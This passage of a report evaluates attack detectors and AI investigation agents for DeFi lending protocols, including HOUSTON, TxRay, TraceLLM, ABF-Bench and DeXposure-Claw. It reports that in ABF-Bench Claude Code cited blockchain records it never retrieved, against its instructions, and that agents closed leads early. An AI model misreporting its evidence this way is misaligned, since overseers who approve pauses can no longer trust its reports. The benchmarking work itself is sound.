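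The main rule that the attack on Euler broke was that collateral, after a safety discount, must be worth at least as much as the debt. HOUSTON's four kinds of invariant are too simple to express that rule, but HOUSTON still detected the theft because the attack also broke a simpler one.

The Millbrook theft might leave no such trace. A deposit followed by a loan is the most ordinary sequence of transactions in a lending protocol, and at the inflated price the loan was within the 75% limit. The loan was unusually large, but Meng and colleagues had tried and dropped an invariant that raised an alert whenever a value passed its previous maximum, because it caused too many false alarms. Comparing the oracle's price with prices on other exchanges would be a better way to catch this theft than either of HOUSTON's models.

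### How many attacks HOUSTON caught

Meng and colleagues measured detection by replaying the histories of 115 Ethereum protocols in order, each up to its first known attack. HOUSTON flagged the attack in 109 cases (94.8%).

In 57 of those 109 detections (52%), the alert pointed directly at the root cause, and the attacker could not have carried out the attack without triggering it. In another 43 (39%), the alert reflected a side effect that a very skilled attacker might have avoided. The other nine were largely luck, because the alert had nothing to do with the flaw. Most of these nine protocols were so new that many transactions looked unusual. Without those nine detections, HOUSTON would have caught 100 of 115 attacks, or 87%.

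Detecting four of the six missed attacks would have required other kinds of invariant. One other attack came within days of the protocol's launch, before HOUSTON had learned anything useful. The remaining attack used a faulty token-transfer function, and to reduce false alarms, HOUSTON ignores direct calls to token-transfer functions.

Other methods did worse on the same attacks. TxSpector, a pattern detector with rules for a few common coding errors, found 25 of the 115. A simple rule that flags any transaction longer than all earlier ones found 46. In a comparison on 28 attacks, HOUSTON caught 27 and BlockGPT caught 15. However, the researchers could not run BlockGPT themselves, so they counted only the attacks in its published lists of the three most abnormal transactions per contract. HOUSTON had no such limit on its alerts.

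HOUSTON is also fast enough for live use. It processed each transaction in 0.21 seconds on average and 3.1 seconds at worst, while Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds.

### How many alarms were false

HOUSTON raised 13,827 false alarms in the 8,586,421 transactions of the historical test, a false-positive rate of 0.16% and an average of 0.4 false alarms per protocol per day. The count may be slightly too high, because the researchers treated every alarm before the known attack as false. In a smaller test on another network, BNB Smart Chain, HOUSTON caught 11 of 12 attacks. It missed the twelfth, but 202 days earlier it had flagged a very similar, unreported attack on the same protocol.

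The number of false alarms varied widely between protocols. HOUSTON raised three in the 363 days before the attack on Poly Network, a bridge. At Euler, it raised 421 in the 469 days before the attack, so a reviewer would have had to dismiss an average of nearly one a day.

The researchers also ran HOUSTON live on 20 of the protocols. Over 20 days in April 2024, it raised 75 alerts on 95,600 relevant transactions (0.08%). Nine protocols had no alerts. Conic Finance had 24, mostly because its developers had added a new pool whose address broke several invariants. Over three weeks in October and November 2025, HOUSTON raised 71 alerts on 108,500 transactions (0.07%), and none was an attack.

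These runs show that HOUSTON can keep up with real traffic and that its false alarms are fairly rare. They don't measure how well it detects attacks, because the researchers reported no attacks on the 20 protocols in either period.

### Why most alerts are still false

A false-positive rate of 0.16% suggests that an alert is nearly always right. In the historical test, the opposite was true:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts = 109 / (109 + 13,827) = 109 / 13,936 ≈ 0.8%

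About 127 of every 128 alerts from HOUSTON were false. There was only one known attack for about every 75,000 transactions, so even a small false-positive rate (the share of harmless transactions flagged) produced far more false alarms than there were attacks. Because of this base-rate problem, catching more attacks would hardly have improved precision, the share of alerts that were correct. Even if HOUSTON had caught all 115 attacks, its precision would still have been 0.8%. For half its alerts to be correct, it would have needed to cut its false alarms from 13,827 to 109, a false-positive rate of about 0.0013%.

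Gai and colleagues describe the same problem with round numbers. If a million transactions contain one attack and a detector flags the most abnormal 0.01%, it raises 100 alerts, of which at most one is correct.

Even a precision of 0.8% is too high an estimate for an ordinary protocol, because the researchers chose these 115 protocols for having suffered an attack and ended each replay at the attack. On average, 120 false alerts preceded each attack. A protocol that ran for ten years before its first attack, with 0.4 false alerts a day, would have about 1,460 false alerts before the real one, a precision of 0.07%. If a protocol is never attacked, every alert is false and precision is zero, however good the detector.

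Established protocols have fewer false alarms relative to their traffic. On a set of popular protocols that each held over $500 million and had no known history of exploitation, HOUSTON's false-positive rate was 0.08%, half its rate in the main test. But popular protocols process more transactions, so a lower rate does not always mean fewer alerts per day.

### The daily load for 100 protocols

A security company might watch 100 protocols at once. The table uses the three measured alert rates and an assumed 15 minutes for a person to check each alert.

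| Test of HOUSTON | False alerts per protocol per day | Alerts per day for 100 protocols | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | 0.4 | 40 | 10 hours |
| Live run, 2024 | 0.19 | 19 | Nearly 5 hours |
| Live run, 2025 | 0.17 | 17 | Just over 4 hours |

A small team could manage 40 alerts a day, but some would arrive at night and at weekends, and the team might have only minutes to act on any one of them. Over a year, the team would see 14,600 alerts. If attackers struck two of the 100 protocols in that time and HOUSTON caught both attacks, one alert in 7,300 would be real. People who see so few real attacks may stop looking closely, which is one reason to have an AI agent dismiss the obvious false alarms first.

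Gai and colleagues argue that a high detection rate can justify many false alarms, because a single attack is so expensive. That is reasonable when a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, but much less so when the response is automatic. Meng and colleagues mention an emergency pause triggered by an alert as one possible use of HOUSTON. If Millbrook connected its pause directly to the detector, 0.4 false alerts a day would shut the protocol down about 146 times a year.

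Pattern rules are more precise because they flag few transactions. DeFiRanger raised 524 alerts, although it processed more than 40 times as many transactions as HOUSTON did in its historical test. But 86 of HOUSTON's 115 attacks were not price manipulation, so DeFiRanger's rules would probably have missed them. A protocol can run both kinds of detector and treat matches with a known attack pattern as more urgent.

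### What the tests leave out

Anomaly detectors need a history of transactions, which new protocols lack. All 23 protocols on which HOUSTON's false-positive rate exceeded 3% had fewer than 800 transactions. When BlockGPT flagged the most abnormal 0.5% of transactions, it caught 55% of attacks on contracts with at least 10,000 transactions, but 21% on those with between 100 and 999. Developers can reduce the problem by running their own test transactions through the detector before launch.

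An old protocol can have the same problem in parts of its code. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) notes that rarely used functions produce too little data for reliable invariants, whichever tool infers them. There may be as little recent data on an emergency function that nobody has called in five years as on one deployed yesterday.

HOUSTON also works best with source code. When it has only a contract's machine code, it skips the invariants and relies on the sequence of calls. A protocol's own developers have the source, but an outside company that monitors many protocols may not. In the BNB Smart Chain test, the researchers started with 20 incidents and excluded seven because only machine code was available for the vulnerable contracts. The result of 11 out of 12 therefore doesn't cover such contracts.

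The detectors' most important gap is probably attacks that use stolen keys. Meng and colleagues excluded attacks that used stolen keys, dishonest administrators or captured governance, because such an attacker can do what a legitimate administrator has done many times before. HOUSTON's 94.8% is therefore a detection rate for attacks on flawed code, and would not apply to the Drift theft, where members of the security council signed the transactions themselves. GenDetect's test did include thefts with leaked keys, but the tool missed several of them. If Marc Zeller is even roughly right that code causes less than 10% of DeFi's problems, these detectors address only a small part of them.

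Some detectors have been tested only on simulated attacks. *Defending the Peg* (Zeng, Ye and Li, 2026) used 100,000 simulated transactions to test a neural network that detects attacks on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value. The network found 97.7% of the attacks, and 39.3% of its alerts were false. The researchers had decided in advance how attacks would differ from normal transactions, for example by giving each attack an 85% chance of using a flash loan and each normal transaction an 8% chance. The test therefore shows that the network can recover these assumptions, but not that real attackers behave that way.

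The simulation also made attacks far too common, at one transaction in 20. The reported figures imply that the network flagged about 3.4% of normal transactions. If it performed equally well on real transactions, and attacks were as rare as in HOUSTON's historical test, its precision would fall from 60.7% to about 0.04%, or one correct alert in 2,600.

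## How does an AI agent investigate an alert?

An alert shows only that a transaction is unusual or resembles a past attack, which doesn't prove theft. In HOUSTON's historical test about 127 of every 128 alerts were false, so an investigating agent will spend most of its time finding harmless explanations and checking them. People who use agents to search for software bugs have had the same problem. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026), finding possible bugs took surprisingly little of the work, and separating the real ones from those that only looked real took much more.

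### Why language models do not read every transaction

A language model is too slow and too expensive to screen a whole blockchain. *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that took a median of 29 minutes and $3.16 to explain one past attack. At that price, screening a blockchain with a million transactions a day would cost more than $3 million a day. But investigating the 40 daily alerts that HOUSTON would raise across 100 protocols would cost about $126 a day.

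Blockaid screens transactions for wallets, exchanges and protocols. Its *Building a Harness That Lets an LLM Explore the Blockchain* (2026) describes a two-tier system in which a detector scores every transaction within milliseconds and an agent investigates only those above a risk threshold. Transactions below the threshold get no further review. This is the company's own account of a product it sells, and it gives no accuracy figures for the detector or the agent.

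The detector is a conventional statistical model. Blockaid's *Scaling exploit detection with AI* says that the detector weighs hundreds of features, such as the transaction's inputs, its simulated results and the account's past behaviour. With each alert, the agent receives a breakdown of the features that raised or lowered the score. For example, the score might be high because someone has just created a large share of a token's supply, even though the account is old and has sent many transactions. The agent would then start by investigating the new tokens.

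The agent investigates when the detector's score is high, regardless of the detector's uncertainty. It can remove false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the detector rates as harmless, because it never sees them. HOUSTON missed 5% of the attacks in its main test, so even a perfect agent placed behind it would miss the same 5%.

Blockaid also uses the agent's verdicts to train the detector. When the agent clears an alert, the transaction becomes an example of harmless activity, and the agent's explanation may show engineers which feature misled the detector. If the agent keeps making the same check, engineers can turn it into a new feature for the detector. As with HOUSTON, one mistaken dismissal could make the detector less likely to flag similar attacks. Blockaid tests new versions of the agent against past verdicts, so a mistaken verdict counts as the right answer until someone corrects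 it.

### The tools and the questions they answer

In Blockaid's system, a lead agent assigns parts of the investigation to specialist agents. One reads contract code, for example, and another follows money across bridges. They can read data and run simulations but cannot send transactions. The table lists their main tools, with examples from Millbrook.

| Tool | Question it answers | Example at Millbrook |
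|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | Which contracts took part, and where did the money go? | Did the borrowed $4.5 million go to the account that put up the collateral? |
| Storage read | Which code actually ran? | Has someone replaced the code behind Millbrook's proxy? |
| Role check | Did the caller have permission? | Is the account that changed a setting one of Millbrook's administrators? |
| Simulation | What would this transaction do? | Would a second loan of the same kind succeed? |
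| Lookup of past transfers | Has the same thing happened before without harm? | Has Millbrook made loans of this size to new accounts? |

Storage reads matter because many protocols use proxies, which forward calls to code at another address. An agent that reads only the code at the address a user called will learn almost nothing about what happened. Most proxies keep the address of the current code in a standard storage location, which the agent can read directly. For proxies that don't follow the standard, *TraceLLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a call to a function that does not exist. The proxy has no matching function, so it forwards the call, and the trace shows the address it was forwarded to.

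The agent also has to read the storage as it was when the transaction ran. If an attacker replaced the code and then restored the original, the current value would point to the original code rather than the attacker's.

Many contracts keep a list of the accounts that may use each privileged function. The agent can check an account's role by querying this list, instead of inferring from the account's behaviour that it is probably an administrator. But a role check can't show who is using the account, so it would have passed the attackers who took over Drift.

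Blockaid says looking up past transfers is its most effective way to clear false alarms. Many protocols use keepers, automated accounts that do routine jobs such as moving deposits between contracts. A keeper may move millions of dollars through several contracts and a bridge, and the trace can look like a theft to anyone who has not seen the same transfer on previous days.

The company divides its investigations into small, numbered checks, such as whether a contract behaves differently depending on the time or whether it disguises who is calling. When a verdict turns out wrong, engineers can trace it to the check that caused it, correct that check and rerun old cases.

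### The $994,000 withdrawal

Blockaid's main example starts with an alert on a transfer of about $994,000 out of a lending pool. The detector had flagged a possible exploit because one contract lost that amount in what looked like an unfair trade, and because the sender's account seemed to have almost no history. A theft and an ordinary withdrawal can leave nearly identical traces, so the agent needed facts from outside the transaction. Its checks amount to testing four explanations:

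1. An attacker created a new account for the theft. The agent found that the account had a transaction count of 498, hundreds of past transactions, about $190,000 in assets and no label linking it to earlier attacks. The detector had misread the transaction count.
2. The sender took control of someone else's wallet. The money had passed through a smart wallet, which is a wallet that is itself a contract. The agent looked up the wallet's owner and found that it was the sender.
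3. The money came through a counterfeit or hijacked pool. The pool was a proxy with published source code, and its administrator was the official pool manager of Syrup, the lending protocol.
4. A lender withdrew its own deposit. The agent followed the transfers one by one. The pool had released $1 million that belonged to the lender and collected about $6,200 in fees, which left the lender with $993,838. The contract that seemed to lose money on an unfair trade was part of the protocol, and it was returning the lender's money.

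Only the fourth explanation fits all the evidence, and the agent reached its verdict of "false positive" within a few minutes. The checks in the first three steps would each be weak alone, since an old account can belong to a thief and a genuine pool can have a flaw. The fourth step is much stronger because it accounts for the money.

The evidence doesn't rule out that a thief had stolen the lender's key, because the thief would have made the same withdrawal from the same account, with the same history. A theft would hardly change the response for Syrup, since its contracts had worked correctly and a pause would only have locked out the other lenders.

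### How TxRay explains an attack

TxRay goes further than deciding whether an alert is real. It tries to find the cause of an attack and then proves that the attack works by repeating it on a copy of the blockchain. It handles attacks that anyone could have carried out using public information, without stolen keys or special permissions. Its only input is the identifier of one or more suspicious transactions and the blockchain they ran on. Six specialist agents then work in turn, under a coordinating agent that can send work back:

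1. The evidence collector fetches the execution trace, the changes in balances and storage, and the contracts' source code. If no source exists, it translates the machine code.
2. The analyser identifies the victim and the attacker's accounts, finds related transactions, such as those that funded the attack, and drafts an explanation. It must support each claim with evidence and can ask the collector for more.
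3. The challenger compares the draft with the evidence. It rejects drafts that contradict the trace, leave out a stage of the attack or contain guesses.
4. Once the challenger accepts the explanation, another agent turns it into written checks that a reproduction must pass. Some are strict, such as that the attacker must profit in the same token as in the real attack. Others allow some tolerance, for example in the size of the profit.
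5. The reproducer writes a program that carries out the attack on a copy of the blockchain from the time of the incident. It has to use new accounts and may not call the attacker's contracts.
6. The validator runs the program, applies the checks and returns failures for revision.

For example, at 09:06 UTC on 1 January 2026, the security firm CertiK warned of suspicious transactions at PRXVT, which paid rewards to people who deposited its tokens. TxRay received one transaction at 09:14 and traced it to five others. The analyser found that the contract did not update its reward records when depositors transferred their deposit receipts, so an attacker could collect rewards on the same deposit more than once.

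The challenger accepted this explanation at 09:44. The written checks required the reproduction to show that an account with no deposit history could collect a reward, and that total deposits stayed the same while the reward pool shrank. The reproduction passed at 09:52. CertiK published its own explanation at 11:13.

The challenger rejected a median of one draft per incident. Speculative wording accounted for 43% of the reasons for rejection, and missing information for 42%. Running the reproduction guards against the model writing plausible code that doesn't do what the attacker did. *From Transactions to Exploits* (2026), which describes a system that builds reproductions directly from attack transactions, also treats validation as essential because language models invent details.

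### How often TxRay was right

Wang, Yu and colleagues first tested TxRay on 114 attacks from October 2024 to November 2025, all after GPT-5.1's training data ended. Two security researchers compared its explanations with those of experts. TxRay found the correct cause in 105 cases (92%) and produced a working reproduction of each.

In two of its nine failures, TxRay could not decode the transaction's inputs. In two others, the starting transaction showed the attacker collecting the money but not the step that exploited the flaw. One of these was the attack on Balancer, which the first public explanations also got wrong. In another two, the analyser had enough evidence but could not connect the code to the attack. In the last three, it mistook the exploit for the protocol's intended behaviour or for ordinary market effects.

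The researchers then ran TxRay live for 62 days, from December 2025 to January 2026. A separate program watched security accounts on the social network X and passed on the identifiers of suspicious transactions without the commentary. Of the 20 real incidents within its scope, TxRay explained 17 correctly. It took a median of 40 minutes to find a cause and 59 minutes to complete a reproduction.

Human experts publicly explained 13 of the incidents whose original warnings had given no cause. TxRay gave a correct explanation first in eight of these, by a median of 192 minutes. The experts were first in three, by no more than 15 minutes. TxRay finished first in the other two but was wrong. One of those was a theft of about $330,000 from the protocol IPOR. The first correct expert explanation came more than 31 hours after TxRay's verdict, so a team that relied on TxRay alone could have worked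 from the wrong verdict for more than a day.

The success rate is also lower when the incidents are weighted by estimated losses. The three that TxRay got wrong accounted for about 43% of the losses across the 20 incidents, and nearly all of that share came from a $26.4 million theft from the Truebit protocol.

TxRay correctly set aside four other live alerts as outside its scope, but those alerts involved estimated losses of $41.4 million. Even if a monitoring agent finds that nobody exploited a public flaw, something else may be wrong, so it would need to investigate stolen keys and misused permissions separately.

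Neither test shows how well TxRay would dismiss false alarms. Every past case was a known attack, and a security account had already publicly warned about the live cases. A detector's alerts would include far more harmless transactions.

Dividing the work among specialist agents seems to matter a great deal. The full system found the correct cause in 17 of the 20 live incidents. The researchers gave the same incidents to two simpler versions that used the same outside tools. A single agent with short instructions found the correct cause in 5, and a single agent with the specialists' main instructions combined found it in 11. With only 20 incidents, the exact differences are uncertain, but the gap between 5 and 17 is too large to be due to chance.

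### Finding the important part of a trace

The May 2025 attack on the protocol Cork produced 362 calls in one transaction, and a language model that reads them all may overlook the few that matter. TxRay's agents decide which parts of a trace to read, while TraceLLM uses a statistical model to choose them.

TraceLLM rebuilds the trace as a tree and divides it into paths, each a chain of calls that starts with the original transaction. It scores every path on five traits:

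- how many further calls its steps trigger;
- how deeply the calls are nested;
- how often the same sequence recurs in the transaction;
- what share of its functions appear on a list of risky ones;
- how rare its functions are among the other paths.

In a test on 15 incidents, the 20 highest-scoring paths for each incident included an average of 84% of the attack's paths.

When the researchers added the contracts directly connected to each suspicious path, the language model correctly identified the attacker and victim in 12 of 15 incidents, up from 11, but the input was about seven times as long. Including contracts up to five steps away quadrupled the length again and brought no further gain.

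The full TraceLLM system, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly explained 19 of 27 incidents with credible expert reports (70%). The best alternative, which combined raw traces with a code scanner's findings, explained 12 (44%), even though the researchers had told the scanner which contracts were attacked. On a larger set of 148 incidents, TraceLLM was right in 66% of cases.

TraceLLM's result can't be fairly compared with TxRay's 92%, because TraceLLM used an older and weaker model and its incidents included insider fraud and stolen keys, which TxRay excludes.

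One of the stolen-key cases shows how hard it is to grade these explanations. In February 2024 an attacker created tokens at the gaming company PlayDapp, with a reported loss of $290 million. The security firm SlowMist's incident database attributes the theft to a leaked private key. TraceLLM correctly reported that the attacker had gained the power to create tokens, but attributed this to a flaw in the contract's access control. The experts counted the report as accurate. The repair depends on the cause, because a team can fix a flaw by changing the code but has to replace a leaked key.

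### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also report a verdict too soon, after finding one plausible explanation but before testing the others. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) addresses this by tracking the agent's conclusions in a list of milestones, such as "transfer identified" and "validation passed", each marked true or false. A planning agent assigns the next task, a worker gathers the evidence and a critic checks it. The planner marks a milestone as true only after reviewing the results, which makes it harder to skip or repeat a step.

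Yu and Knottenbelt tested the LOCARD system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 1,200 transfers between blockchains. It had to find the deposit on one chain that had led to a given payment on another. The correct deposit was among its candidates at least 93% of the time. Its first choice was correct 4% to 62% of the time, depending on the two blockchains.

A program that followed the same tracing rules without a language model did as well as LOCARD or slightly better on every route. LOCARD cost about $0.20 and took one to two minutes per transfer. The test shows that an agent can follow a set procedure reliably. The researchers did not compare LOCARD with a version that lacked the record of beliefs, so the test doesn't establish whether the record improves the results.

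Newer models still stop early on larger investigations. In *ABF-Bench*, Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt (2026) asked agents to trace money stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Each of the 31 tasks began with known stolen funds and allowed between 98 and 510 queries. The agents had to cite the blockchain records supporting each transfer they reported, and a transfer counted as found only if the agent had retrieved those records.

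| Method | Transfers found | Query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that explores every branch level by level | 88% | 92% |
| The researchers' own agent, with GPT-5.5 | 75% | 47% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 47% | 33% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 16% |

The researchers' agent and Codex used the same model, so the difference between 75% and 47% comes from the software and instructions around it. The researchers' agent kept a working memory of its findings and open leads, and had instructions to continue until it had dealt with every lead or run out of queries. Even so, it used less than half its budget on average. In some runs it marked its remaining leads as closed and submitted, and keeping a list of leads doesn't help if the agent closes them too easily.

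Claude Code scored low for a different reason. In 29 of its 31 runs, it cited records it had never retrieved in full, although the instructions forbade this. Most of those records supported its claims, and its score would have been 54% if they had counted. It may have remembered some details from its training data, since it named the Bybit theft in many runs without having been told of it. To a person who has to approve a pause, a correct guess with a citation looks the same as a checked fact, but ordinary software can tell them apart by comparing each citation with the log of the agent's queries.

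The agents were better than the fixed program at recognising where to stop tracing stolen money. Tracing should stop when the money enters an exchange that pools its customers' deposits, because later withdrawals may belong to other people. The researchers' agent stopped at 89% of the stopping points that the task had not identified in advance, while the fixed program recognised none of them and kept tracing.

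*AMLBench* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on 24 real cases. On average, 81% of the transfers it reported were relevant, and it found 60% of all the relevant transfers. In the three largest cases, which each had more than 48,000 relevant transfers, it found less than 2% of them. The agent had at most 50 rounds of queries, too few for any agent to read everything one account at a time. The researchers suggest keeping a record of unexplored branches and unfinished queries, though the working memory in ABF-Bench suggests a record alone won't be enough.

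These tests concern tracing money after a theft, which involves far more records than most alerts. The results still suggest a sensible division of work, in which fixed software follows every branch and enforces a list of required checks, while the language model interprets the findings. At Millbrook, the software could reject a verdict of "harmless" on a large loan until the agent had compared the oracle's price with prices on other exchanges.

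### What a successful simulation proves

TxRay counts a simulated opportunity as profitable if

value after − value before − fees > 0

where the values are the attacker's total holdings, measured in one currency. In an attack on the Valinity protocol in January 2026, the attacker's holdings rose from 18.4981 to 40.6168 ether, with fees of about 0.0003 ether, a profit of 22.1184 ether. Anyone with the same copy of the blockchain can rerun the simulation and get the same result. It settles whether the effect is possible.

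A profitable transaction may be arbitrage rather than theft. The formula holds for both, and Wang, Yu and colleagues deliberately include ordinary arbitrage in their definition of an opportunity that anyone can take. A simulation also can't reveal intent, because the same transaction could come from a thief or from someone moving the money to safety before a thief can take it.

The Millbrook case has the same limitation. The simulated second loan succeeded, but it would also have succeeded if every exchange had shown the same $6 price. The agent therefore has to use the price comparison, rather than the simulation, to tell a theft from an ordinary loan.

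Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference precise:

odds of an attack after a check = odds before × (chance of this result in an attack / chance of this result in a harmless case)

The odds that a HOUSTON alert was a real attack started at about 1 to 127. Suppose that the oracle's price differs sharply from prices on other exchanges in 90% of attacks and in 1% of harmless alerts (both figures are invented for illustration). Finding such a difference multiplies the odds by 90, to 90 to 127, or a probability of about 41%. A second, independent check of the same strength would raise it to about 98%. The simulated loan succeeds for both attacks and harmless alerts, so it barely changes the probability, but it helps in judging how much money is at risk if the alert is real.

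A successful reproduction also doesn't prove that the agent has found the right cause, or all of it. TxRay derives its written checks from its own explanation, so a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the checks. In the live test, it named the wrong cause for two incidents, including the $26.4 million Truebit theft, but still completed a reproduction for both. About half of its 105 correct reproductions of past attacks contained specific values the attacker had chosen, such as amounts. These programs show that the attack works with those values, but not which others would work. If a team blocks only the route the agent reproduced, a similar one may remain open.

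A failed simulation is even weaker evidence. At Valinity, the validator rejected TxRay's first reproduction because the program called the attacker's own contract. The second failed because the program had not recreated the market price the attack depended on. The third set up that price first, and the attack succeeded. An agent that took the second failure as proof of safety would have dismissed a real theft.

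## How often does an AI agent recommend action when none is needed?

A false alarm from a detector takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. A wrong recommendation from the investigating agent is more serious because it could lead people to pause a healthy protocol. *DeXposure-Claw* provides the most direct measurement of how often this kind of error occurs. The system tracks risk across DeFi protocols and writes tickets for a human supervisor. It works week by week and looks for weaknesses that could spread between protocols, not for live attacks, so its error rate doesn't apply to an agent that guards a single protocol. The reasons for its errors probably do.

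### How the system reaches a recommendation

One protocol is exposed to another if it holds tokens that the other issued. If Millbrook held $5 million of another protocol's token as collateral, that protocol's collapse would leave some of Millbrook's loans without backing. *DeXposure* (2025), which introduced the dataset of these exposures, found that they have become more concentrated in a few key protocols.

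The system processes one snapshot of this network each week, in four layers:

1. Forecast. A statistical model, *DeXposure-FM*, predicts the network 1, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. The system also draws 50 random versions of each forecast to measure the uncertainty.
2. Monitors and stress tests. Fixed code measures five properties of the predicted network, such as how concentrated the exposures are. It raises an alert if one of them is more than two standard deviations from its average over the past 42 weeks. It also calculates the losses from five imagined shocks, including the failure of the largest protocol and the failure of every bridge.
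3. Drafting. A language model receives these results, but not the raw transactions, and drafts tickets. Each ticket names an action, the protocols it applies to and the evidence for it.
4. Gates. Fixed rules withhold the strongest recommendations if the quality of the data or the confidence of the alerts is too low.

A ticket can propose one of four actions, from mildest to strongest: Monitor, Investigate, Recommend-Reduce and Contingency. The last two count as interventions. The language model's instructions allow Recommend-Reduce only when the overall risk is at least "elevated" and the protocol's own risk score is at least 0.75. Contingency requires "critical" overall risk and a score of at least 0.90. But the language model assigns these ratings itself, so if it overestimates a risk, the thresholds won't stop it from recommending an unnecessary intervention.

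### Measuring false interventions

The researchers compared each recommendation with what happened over the next four weeks. They ranked protocols by how many dollars of exposure they had lost and counted the top 5%, about 283 protocols each week, as stressed. An intervention was correct if its target was one of them:

false-intervention rate = targets of strong action that were not stressed / all targets of strong action

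Suppose the agent recommends reducing exposure to Millbrook and four other protocols. Four weeks later, three of the five are among the stressed protocols and two are not. The false-intervention rate for that week is 2/5 = 0.4. The rate excludes protocols that the agent recommended only monitoring or investigating.

A supervisor who receives a strong recommendation needs to know how often such recommendations are wrong. The false-intervention rate measures this, whereas a detector's false-positive rate measures the share of harmless transactions that it flags.

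The "stressed" label is an imperfect test of whether a protocol needed action. Even in a calm month, some protocols will be in the top 5% by dollar losses, so an intervention can count as correct when nothing serious happened. A small protocol that loses everything can also rank below a large one that loses 2%. The researchers chose dollar losses because a ranking by percentage would fill up with tiny protocols that a regulator has little reason to worry about.

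### Results over 29 weeks

The test used 29 weeks of data from 2025 that the researchers had not used to build the system. The table compares a cautious set of fixed rules with three versions that used Claude Opus 4.7.

| System | Weeks with an intervention | Precision of all named targets | Share of stressed protocols found | False-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no forecast | 0 | 0.72 | 0.004 | Undefined |
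| Opus 4.7, current data only | 0 | 0.575 | 0.009 | Undefined |
| Opus 4.7 with forecasts | 17 | 0.57 | 0.012 | 0.448 |
| Opus 4.7 with forecasts and safety gate | 16 | 0.58 | 0.012 | 0.437 |

All four systems found very few of the stressed protocols, mainly because they named few targets. The gated version named about six a week, so even if every one had been correct, it would have found only 2% of the 283 stressed protocols.

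The fixed rules never recommended a strong action, so a supervisor who relied on them would receive no calls for intervention, whether needed or not. The rules found about one stressed protocol a week. Their precision was 0.72, but this was based on so few tickets that a rerun gave 0.63.

In the gated version, the rate was 0.374 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.190 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between Opus and Sonnet could easily be due to chance. Gemini intervened far less often but was also much worse at finding stressed protocols. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of stressed protocols found, was 0.0139, compared with 0.0288 for Sonnet.

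The researchers' way of averaging probably understates the rate for all of these systems. They describe their headline figures as means over all 29 weeks, and they seem to count a week without interventions as zero. If so, an agent that intervened in only one week out of ten, and was wrong every time, would have a rate of 0.1.

For the gated version with Opus, undoing this effect gives

0.437 × 29 / 16 ≈ 0.79

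In a typical week when the agent recommended strong action, about one in five of its targets would then have been right, compared with about 58% across all its tickets.

### True evidence, wrong conclusion

The agent recommended action too often because it drew stronger conclusions than its accurate evidence supported. A second language model, acting as a judge, confirmed that the tickets cited real evidence every time, so invented facts were not the problem.

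Opus 4.7 never intervened when it had only current data. When it also had forecasts and stress tests, it intervened in 17 of the 29 weeks, but the precision of its targets hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions for the current-data version stressed that it had no forecasts, and in one ticket the model gave the lack of forecasts as its reason for not intervening.

In a ticket dated 24 March 2025, the agent correctly recommended reducing exposure to three large protocols, all of which were among those under stress four weeks later. The largest had $9.35 billion in predicted exposure, and its failure in the stress test wiped out 18.67% of all exposure in the network.

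On 28 April the agent made the same recommendation for three large protocols, including two of those from March. The stress test now showed a loss of 22.14%, so the evidence looked even stronger. None of the three turned out to be stressed, because the largest losses in the following weeks were mostly at smaller protocols.

A stress test measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so testing the largest protocol in a concentrated network will produce an alarming result every week, whether or not the protocol is in trouble. Millbrook's simulated second loan likewise shows only how much a thief could take.

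The researchers blame the language model for reading too much into the forecasts, but their own results suggest that it isn't the only cause, and that a fixed rule that treats size as a sign of danger will make similar mistakes. They also tested a version that used fixed rules instead of a language model to turn the forecasts into tickets. Without its confidence gate, that version had a false-intervention rate of 0.429, close to that of the language model.

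*ReguSim* (2026), a test on simulated trades, found that language models made a related mistake when monitoring trading. They treated nearby suspicious trades as evidence against a harmless one. Conventional models that scored features of the trade itself avoided some of these false alarms.

A reader can't easily spot such a mistake from the explanation. The judge gave the wrong April ticket 3 out of 5 for quality, one point less than the correct March ticket, even though it had information on which protocols had become stressed. Across the test, the correlation between explanation quality and intervention accuracy was only 0.31.

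Disagreement between drafts might be a better warning. The system drafted its tickets three times from the same evidence, and in the gated version the targets and severities overlapped by only about 44%. A system could withhold any strong recommendation that does not appear in all three drafts, but this check would not have helped if all three contained the same misreading of the stress test.

### Do the gates make the system safe?

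The researchers conclude that safety comes from the gates and human review rather than the choice of language model. The results support this conclusion when the data are very poor, but not when the data are good.

The data-health gate averages four checks, which cover how recent and complete the data are, whether the network's structure looks normal, and whether there are unexplained discrepancies. If the average falls below 0.7, the system enters a safe mode in which it can recommend Monitor or Investigate, but nothing stronger.

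The researchers tested the confidence gate by running the system on damaged data with and without it. Hiding 90% of the links between protocols and 90% of the other details lowered the health score to 0.587. Without the gate, the system made 57 interventions, with a false-intervention rate of 0.51. With the gate, it made none, which prevented the false interventions but also blocked the correct ones, about half of the total.

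When the researchers hid 80% of the data, the health score was still 0.751, so the gate never triggered. The system made 25 interventions, with a false-intervention rate of 0.40. The rate was 0.541 in a run without the gate, and the paper credits the gate with the improvement. But a gate that never triggered can't have lowered the rate, so the difference is probably random variation between runs.

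Averaging the checks is part of the weakness. If each check ranges from 0 to 1, three perfect results and one complete failure give

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

which is enough to pass. The data could be hopelessly out of date and still qualify as healthy. Raising the threshold to 0.85 blocked all interventions in every test with damaged data, but a separate minimum for each check would address the problem more directly.

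On clean data, adding the safety gate to the language-model version reduced the false-intervention rate from 0.448 to 0.437, far less than the apparent random variation in the damaged-data test. The number of weeks with interventions fell from 17 to 16. If the overall rate counts weeks without interventions as zero, the rate in the other weeks rose slightly, from about 0.76 to 0.79.

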